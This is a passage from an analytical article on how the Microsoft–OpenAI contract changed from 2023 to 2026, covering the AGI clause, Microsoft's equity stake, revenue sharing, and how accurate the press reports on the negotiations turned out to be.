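The December account also suggested that the profit test was the only test for AGI under the 2023 agreement, while the June 2025 account describes it as an addition to the board's original power. If the June account is right, OpenAI could still act under the older test without Microsoft's cooperation. That would explain why Microsoft was so worried about the clause despite having a say over the profit test.

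The threshold may also have been rising. A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board from its president, Brad Smith, gave a return of $92 billion that would grow by 20% a year from 2025, according to The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM.’* The Next Web called this a projection, but $92 billion is also the cap on Microsoft's profits that Fortune had found in the deal documents. The Information reported that the cap had since gone up. If the 20% increase applied to the cap, Microsoft's part of the threshold would have been about $110 billion in 2025 and $275 billion by 2030, and OpenAI's systems would have had to become 20% more profitable each year to keep pace with it.

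### What Microsoft stood to lose

Descriptions of the penalty vary a lot. The Information said OpenAI could cut off Microsoft's access to its technology. The Wall Street Journal, as summarized in OODA Loop's *OpenAI, Microsoft Rift Hinges on How Smart AI Can Get*, reported that OpenAI could limit access to its future technology. Nadella's 2026 testimony supports the Journal's version. Under the initial agreements, Microsoft received no interest in technology OpenAI developed after reaching AGI.

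One source told The Information in December 2024 that Microsoft would get everything OpenAI built by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. This is hard to believe, because Microsoft spent the following summer bargaining for access after AGI, which it probably wouldn't have done if it already had that access. Most likely, Microsoft could keep using older models after AGI but would get nothing new, which would have been of limited use because models go out of date within months.

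The Journal also reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the contract barred Microsoft from developing AGI itself until 2030. If both terms applied at once, Microsoft could have lost access to OpenAI's best systems without being free to build its own. Copilot and much of Microsoft's AI business on Azure ran on OpenAI's models, so the company had reason to give something up to get the clause removed, even if it thought an early declaration of AGI was unlikely.

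### A safeguard or a bargaining chip?

The clause was meant to keep a technology that might change the world from ending up solely with one profit-driven company. That was a reasonable worry with Microsoft, which held an exclusive license to commercialize OpenAI's work, apart from OpenAI's own right to do so. Whoever controlled a system that could do most valuable work better than people might gain enormous economic power. The clause would let a nonprofit with a duty to humanity decide what happened next.

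The financial columnist Matt Levine joked about the result in 2023, in a passage that Willison quotes. OpenAI's board would pay the investors their capped return, tell them "bye" and go back to running OpenAI for the benefit of humanity. The investors would have "no legal recourse", because they had agreed to this. The joke fairly described what the 2019 structure was designed to allow.

Nadella objected that nobody could say when AGI had arrived. According to The Information, he dismissed talk of its arrival as "AGI hype" and as gaming benchmarks, the standard tests companies use to compare their models. He thought a real test would be whether the world economy grew by 10% a year, roughly three times its usual rate. The Information reported that "everyone laughed at" the clause in 2019, but by 2025 Altman was suggesting that AGI was close.

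Each man's view suited his company, since Microsoft would pay more to get rid of the clause if AGI was close, but the contract would probably expire before AGI was recognized if that required years of extraordinary growth. Still, Nadella was right that the original test was too vague for a decision worth so much money, especially when the company making the decision would benefit from it.

OpenAI's own conduct also made the clause harder to defend as a safeguard. A person involved in the talks described it to the Financial Times as a mutual deterrent that OpenAI used as leverage. Nadella wanted to remove it, while OpenAI was willing to accept a weaker version. The companies discussed replacing "AGI" with "artificial superintelligence", a threshold that would be reached later.

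A protection for humanity is hard to defend if the organization responsible for it will trade it for better commercial terms. Cutting off Microsoft also would not by itself have spread the benefits of AGI more widely, because the technology would have stayed with OpenAI, which was preparing for a possible stock market listing. The best reply is that OpenAI, unlike Microsoft, would at least still have had a nonprofit in control.

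### Bloomberg's July story

On 29 July 2025, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft and OpenAI were close to a compromise. Bass may have worked on this story, but no available version confirms it. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Nears OpenAI Agreement for Ongoing Tech Access* (2025) has no byline, and the South China Morning Post's reprint credits only Bloomberg. Matt Day is more likely to have written it, because he discussed the story on Bloomberg's television program, according to a listing in Alpha Spread's *Microsoft in Advanced Talks to Secure Continued Access to OpenAI Technology*.

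Two people familiar with the negotiations said the new terms would let Microsoft use OpenAI's latest models and other technology even after OpenAI decided it had reached AGI. Three people said an agreement could come within weeks, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft nears OpenAI agreement for ongoing tech access* (2025). Two of them said Altman and Nadella had discussed the restructuring that month at a conference in Sun Valley, Idaho. Some sources warned that the talks could still run into trouble.

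In *Microsoft pushes for AGI-proof deal with OpenAI*, Çıtak (2025) writes that the story also reported that Microsoft might receive a stake in the "low- to mid-30% range". One source said OpenAI wanted guarantees that Microsoft would deploy its technology safely, particularly as AGI came closer. This request makes sense if OpenAI was about to give up its power to withhold AGI from Microsoft. But a promise to be careful is much weaker than the ability to cut off access, and Çıtak does not say who would judge whether Microsoft had kept its promise.

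The later Financial Times story supported the sources who expected trouble, describing the talks as stalled and the restructuring as likely to slip into 2026. OpenAI wanted to sell its API through Google's and Amazon's clouds, but Microsoft wanted to keep its exclusive right to host it. The API brought in about a quarter of OpenAI's revenue. The companies considered an exception for government customers only. They also had not settled whether Microsoft would get only the finished models or also learn more about how OpenAI trained them.

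### How much equity, and in exchange for what?

The day after Bass and Ghaffary's article, The Information reported that OpenAI had told investors it would cut the percentage of revenue it paid Microsoft by at least half by the end of the decade, according to Reuters' *OpenAI plans to cut Microsoft revenue share after restructuring, The Information reports* (2025). OpenAI still had to negotiate the cut it was presenting to investors. Another version of the Reuters story, *OpenAI plans to cut Microsoft revenue share after restructuring*, gives Microsoft's stated position that revenue sharing flowed "both ways" and that the main terms would last through 2030.

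The Information later gave more precise figures, which The Decoder summarized in *Microsoft to hold a third of OpenAI*. Microsoft's share would fall from just under 20% to about 8% by 2030, which would let OpenAI keep more than $50 billion.

Reporters also gave different accounts of the equity that Microsoft wanted or might receive.

| When | Original reporting | Microsoft's equity | Related terms | Account used |
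|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Financial Times | Microsoft offers to give up part of its stake | Access to technology developed after 2030 | The Irish Times |
| June 2025 | Wall Street Journal | Microsoft wants more than OpenAI will give | Access after AGI | Jackson |
| June 2025 | The Information | OpenAI offers 33% | Microsoft gives up its right to future profits | Jackson |
| July 2025 | Bloomberg | Low to mid 30% range | Access after AGI | Çıtak |
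| Later in 2025 | Financial Times | 30% to 35% | API, intellectual property and AGI clause unsettled | The Decoder |
| Later in 2025 | The Information | One-third | Lower revenue share, no board seat | The Decoder |

The first two rows seem to conflict, but both could be accurate. Three people with direct knowledge of the talks told the Financial Times that Microsoft was offering to give up equity. Five weeks later, the Journal's sources said Microsoft was holding out for more equity than OpenAI would offer, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI May Raise the Antitrust Weapon Against its Partner Microsoft*. Microsoft may have hardened its position in between, or it may have started from a very high demand and offered to reduce it in return for longer access. The Financial Times did not give the size of the stake Microsoft was offering to reduce.

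Some of the accounts probably also favored one side. The Information's description of Microsoft demanding further concessions came from a person who had spoken to an OpenAI executive, and OpenAI had an interest in making Microsoft look greedy.

The 33% offer looked generous. SoftBank's March funding round valued OpenAI at $300 billion, so a third would have been worth about $100 billion on paper. That was more than the original $92 billion cap on Microsoft's profits, and the value of the shares would not be capped.

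The revenue cut makes the offer look less generous. The $50 billion at stake was a tenth of the $500 billion valuation at which OpenAI was soon discussing a share sale. Because Microsoft would own a third of the company that kept the money, its net cost would be roughly $33 billion, spread over several years and dependent on OpenAI's sales forecasts. Microsoft therefore had good reason to ask for more than a third, or for something else, such as access to models after 2030. It ended up with roughly 27%, less than any of the percentages reported during the talks.

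## How did the reporting compare with the terms the companies agreed?

Microsoft and OpenAI announced a tentative agreement on 11 September 2025, about six weeks after Bloomberg's sources said a deal could come within weeks. Their joint statement (OpenAI, 2025) was three sentences long and gave no terms. The companies had signed a non-binding memorandum of understanding and were working on a final contract.

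The same day, OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, said the nonprofit would control the new public benefit corporation and own part of it. The nonprofit's stake would be worth at least $100 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Realignment to Give Nonprofit Over $100 Billion Stake* (2025), which has no byline. That was at least a fifth of the $500 billion valuation OpenAI was then discussing. Neither company said how much Microsoft would receive.

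### The October 2025 terms

The partners signed a final contract the following month, and OpenAI (2025) published the main terms on 28 October. Microsoft backed the conversion and held an investment valued at about $135 billion, or roughly 27% of the company. The Financial Times had expected the restructuring to slip into 2026, so the partners settled their last disputes sooner than its sources thought.

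OpenAI would still decide when to declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. This fixed the worst fault of the original clause, that OpenAI could judge its own claim to have reached AGI. The companies did not publish who would choose the experts or what test they would apply.

Microsoft would also lose much less than before if OpenAI reached AGI. It could use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any built after AGI, with "appropriate safety guardrails". The July Bloomberg story had been right about this access. In the version reprinted by the South China Morning Post, sources said Microsoft was trying to avoid suddenly losing the technology before the old contract expired in 2030. The agreed terms gave it access for two years beyond that date. The guardrails are probably a version of the safety guarantees that one source said OpenAI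 wanted, but the companies did not explain them.

If the panel verified AGI, Microsoft would still lose its exclusive rights and its revenue share. It would also lose access to OpenAI's research (the confidential methods used to develop models, and any models kept for internal use), which would end in 2030 in any case. The Financial Times had reported that the partners could not agree on whether Microsoft would learn how OpenAI trained its models. They eventually agreed that it would, for a limited time. Microsoft's rights to the models' architecture, their weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the code for running them did not depend on the panel.

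The commercial terms went in both directions:

- OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on new computing.
- OpenAI's API stayed exclusive to Azure until AGI, except that US national security agencies could use it on any cloud. The Financial Times had reported talk of an exception for government customers.
- OpenAI could develop products with other companies and sell those that were not API products on any cloud. It could also release some open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.
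- OpenAI's consumer hardware was no longer covered by Microsoft's rights.
- The revenue share would continue until the panel verified AGI, but OpenAI could spread its payments over a longer period.

Under the agreed terms, Microsoft could "now" pursue AGI alone or with other companies, wording that supports earlier reports that the contract had forbidden this. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build AGI before OpenAI declared it, the models still could not exceed a computing limit, which the companies set well above what the leading models of the time had needed.

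Fortune's Nolan (2025) judged that, on the surface, Microsoft had won substantial concessions. Axios' *What to know about OpenAI's new deal with Microsoft* (2025) emphasized that the companies were freer to compete with each other and said they had settled their differences "for now, anyway". That caution was justified, since the companies rewrote several of the terms within six months.

### Was the stake 27% or 32.5%?

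The announcement put Microsoft's stake at 27%, or 32.5% without OpenAI's "recent funding rounds". The 27% figure counts every owner, including employees, investors and the nonprofit, as if all rights to receive shares had already become shares. A 27% stake worth $135 billion implies that the whole company is worth $500 billion.

If the newer funding rounds reduced Microsoft's stake from 32.5% to 27%, everyone who held a stake before those rounds kept about 83% of their original percentage (27 divided by 32.5). The newer investors therefore owned about 17% of the company, worth $85 billion.

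OpenAI did not name the rounds, but judging by the arithmetic, they were probably its two most recently completed. In October 2024 it sold $6.6 billion of equity at a valuation of $157 billion, or about 4.2% of the company. In March 2025 it raised $40 billion at $300 billion, or about 13.3%, which slightly diluted the October investors. After that dilution, the two stakes total 17%, assuming both valuations included the new money.

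The four earlier reports that put a percentage on Microsoft's stake ranged from 30% to about 35%. All are close to 32.5%, and none fits 27%. Whether the reporters were right depends on what total their sources used to calculate the percentage, which the published accounts do not explain.

The sources probably left the newer investors' shares out of their percentages. Those investors' contracts already set out their equity, so Microsoft was bargaining with OpenAI over how to divide the rest. Part of SoftBank's money also depended on the restructuring and had not yet arrived. If so, the Financial Times range of 30% to 35% becomes 25% to 29% of the whole company, and Microsoft's final stake falls in the middle of that range.

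It would also make OpenAI's reported June offer of 33% less generous than it looked. The offer would have come to about 27.4% of the whole company, or $82 billion at the $300 billion valuation of the time. That is below the $92 billion cap on Microsoft's old profit right, whereas a full 33% would have been above it. It is also almost exactly the percentage Microsoft accepted in October, so four more months of talks would have won it better terms on other matters but hardly any extra equity.

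Readers would naturally take a report that Microsoft might own a third of OpenAI to mean a third of the whole company. If the sources meant that too, Microsoft ended up at least three percentage points below the Financial Times range, and each point was worth $5 billion. It seems more likely that the sources meant a share of a narrower base, because that would make four separate reports roughly correct, but no published document confirms it.

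### The April 2026 revision

On 27 April 2026, Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI (2026) published identical statements about an amended agreement. The amendment was at least the third revision since the start of 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026).

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's license to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
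| Cloud for OpenAI's API | Azure only until AGI, except for US national security customers | Any cloud |
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, at the same percentage, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's revenue payments to OpenAI | Continue | End |
| Microsoft's access to research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI, or 2030 | Not mentioned |

Microsoft's exclusive license and the Azure-only API had therefore lasted six months under the October contract, though the API had been exclusive to Azure for much longer. In January 2025, Microsoft (2025) had told customers that this exclusivity, its revenue sharing and its access to OpenAI's technology would all continue through 2030. OpenAI got the freedom it had wanted the previous summer to sell through Amazon's and Google's clouds. But its products still have to appear first on Azure unless Microsoft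 "cannot and chooses not to" support what they need. Taken literally, this wording means Microsoft would lose its priority only if it both lacked the capability and declined to add it.

The link between AGI and OpenAI's payments was also short-lived. On 27 February the companies said that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it were unchanged. Two months later they made the payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison, who quotes both statements, took the second to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Verge concluded the same.

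They are almost certainly right in practice. Under the October terms, AGI would have ended Microsoft's exclusivity, its revenue share and its access to research. By April, the exclusivity was gone and the revenue share no longer depended on AGI. The companies did not mention research access, so reaching AGI could in theory still end those rights, but they would expire in 2030 regardless.

Microsoft removed the risk that an AGI declaration would end its share of OpenAI's revenue, and accepted a cap on that share in return. The cap resembles the 2019 terms, which gave Microsoft a capped right to OpenAI's profits. Microsoft had just exchanged that right for uncapped shares. Neither company published the new cap, so outsiders can't tell how much Microsoft gave up.

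The cap also makes it hard to judge The Information's reports that OpenAI would pay Microsoft a much smaller percentage of its revenue by 2030. The companies kept the percentage the same, so the cut did not happen in the form OpenAI had described to its investors, but a low enough cap would save OpenAI as much money.

### Which claims held up?

The table compares the main reported claims with what happened. It includes some by other reporters because the terms overlap.

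| Claim | Article and confirmed author | Sourcing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft would receive almost half of OpenAI's returns up to a cap | December 2023, Bass and Nylen | One person | Documents support a cap, but not the fraction |
| OpenAI might become a public benefit corporation | September 2024, Metz, Ludlow, Ghaffary and Bass | People familiar with the talks | Confirmed in October 2025 |
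| Altman might receive a 7% stake | September 2024, same four reporters | People familiar with the talks | Altman received no equity |
| Altman's firing ended Microsoft's plan to invest tens of billions more | January 2025, Bass | Several people on the plan, one on the reason | Still anonymous |
| Microsoft was the biggest holdout among investors | May 2025, Bass and Ghaffary | Several people | Still anonymous |
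| The talks covered licensing and revenue sharing | May 2025, Bass and Ghaffary | One person | Confirmed, since both changed |
| Microsoft might keep access to new models after AGI | July 2025, Bloomberg, no confirmed author | Two people | Confirmed, through 2032 |
| Microsoft might receive a stake in the low to mid 30% range | July 2025, Bloomberg, no confirmed author | Unnamed people | Fits 32.5% but not 27% |
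| OpenAI would at least halve the percentage of revenue it paid | May 2025, The Information | What OpenAI told investors | Percentage unchanged in April 2026, with a new cap |
| The contract barred Microsoft from building AGI alone | 2025, Wall Street Journal | People familiar with the matter | Supported by the October 2025 terms |

The October announcement confirms what a single person told Bass and Ghaffary, that licensing and revenue sharing were under discussion. But published terms are poor evidence of what each partner wanted. The announcement cannot show that Microsoft was the biggest holdout, because Microsoft would have announced its support in much the same words after an easy negotiation.

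In *OpenAI Seeks New Financial Concessions From Microsoft, a Top Shareholder*, published in The Information, Muppidi and Holmes also reported that OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to restructure. They described talks in their eighth month with "no end in sight". Their reporting is separate from Bloomberg's, though the two outlets could have spoken to some of the same people.

Nadella testified in Musk's lawsuit that Microsoft had no claim to technology developed after AGI, which supports Bloomberg's more cautious wording that Microsoft would lose "some rights". It also came out at the trial that Microsoft had a right to take part in OpenAI's major decisions, which makes it more plausible that Microsoft had power over the restructuring.

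Bass and Ghaffary wrote that Microsoft "has invested" $13.75 billion in OpenAI, a figure many others also used, but Microsoft had paid less than that, according to its accounts. In its annual report for the year to June 2026, Microsoft put its total commitments at $13 billion, of which it had paid $11.9 billion. The $13 billion may not include the $750 million that Microsoft reportedly added in October 2024, which would exactly explain the difference between the two totals. Even with that money added, Microsoft had paid only about $12.65 billion by June 2026, more than a year after the article.

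### What Microsoft's stake and sales were worth by late 2026

On Microsoft's earnings call the day after the October 2025 announcement, Nadella told investors that the company had "roughly 10Xed our investment". This is correct on paper, since $135 billion is a little over ten times $13 billion. But the gain was based on the price other investors had paid, and Microsoft had not sold its shares at that price.

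Microsoft accounts for the stake using the equity method, under which an investor records its share of another company's gains and losses instead of the market value of its holding. In June 2026, Microsoft's equity-method investments, including OpenAI, had a combined recorded value of $12 billion. OpenAI reduced Microsoft's income by $4.8 billion in fiscal 2025 and raised it by $6.5 billion in fiscal 2026. Most of the 2026 gain came from the restructuring, which left Microsoft with a smaller share of a company that had more assets.

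Microsoft also said in the report that its rights in a liquidation differ from its percentage of ownership, but it did not describe those rights. It may therefore still have some priority over other owners if OpenAI fails, as it did under the old profit agreement.

Microsoft's stake has shrunk as OpenAI has raised money from others. It fell from roughly 27% in October 2025 to about 25% in June 2026 and 24% in September, according to 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026). Its value has probably risen anyway. By November, OpenAI was raising funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). At that valuation, a 24% stake would be worth $300 billion, before any further dilution from the new funding.

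Microsoft's sales to OpenAI have grown even faster. Including the revenue share, they came to $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026, or about 7% of Microsoft's total revenue. In the next three months they reached $10 billion, or about 11%. That was more than Microsoft earned in the quarter from Xbox or from search and advertising, as Bishop (2026) pointed out in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*.

OpenAI's revenue in the same quarter was also $10 billion, according to a person cited by The Straits Times. Its charges from Microsoft were therefore about as large as its revenue, and it needed other money, such as investors' funds, to cover the rest of its costs.

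Microsoft does not disclose how much of the $10 billion was revenue share and how much was cloud services. If OpenAI still pays 20% of its revenue, a figure neither company has confirmed, the revenue share would be about $2 billion and nearly all the rest would be computing. The only figure for the revenue share alone comes from leaked documents that TechCrunch reported on in November 2025, as summarized by 24matins. According to the documents, Microsoft received a net $865.8 million in the first nine months of 2025.

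Microsoft has yet to receive some of its recent revenue from OpenAI in cash. At the end of September 2026, OpenAI owed it $7.2 billion for past transactions, up from $6 billion in June. That is about 66 days of sales to OpenAI at the quarter's rate, slightly longer than the 30 to 60 days that Microsoft's payment terms generally allow. This may be partly because the companies agreed in October 2025 to spread out the revenue-share payments.
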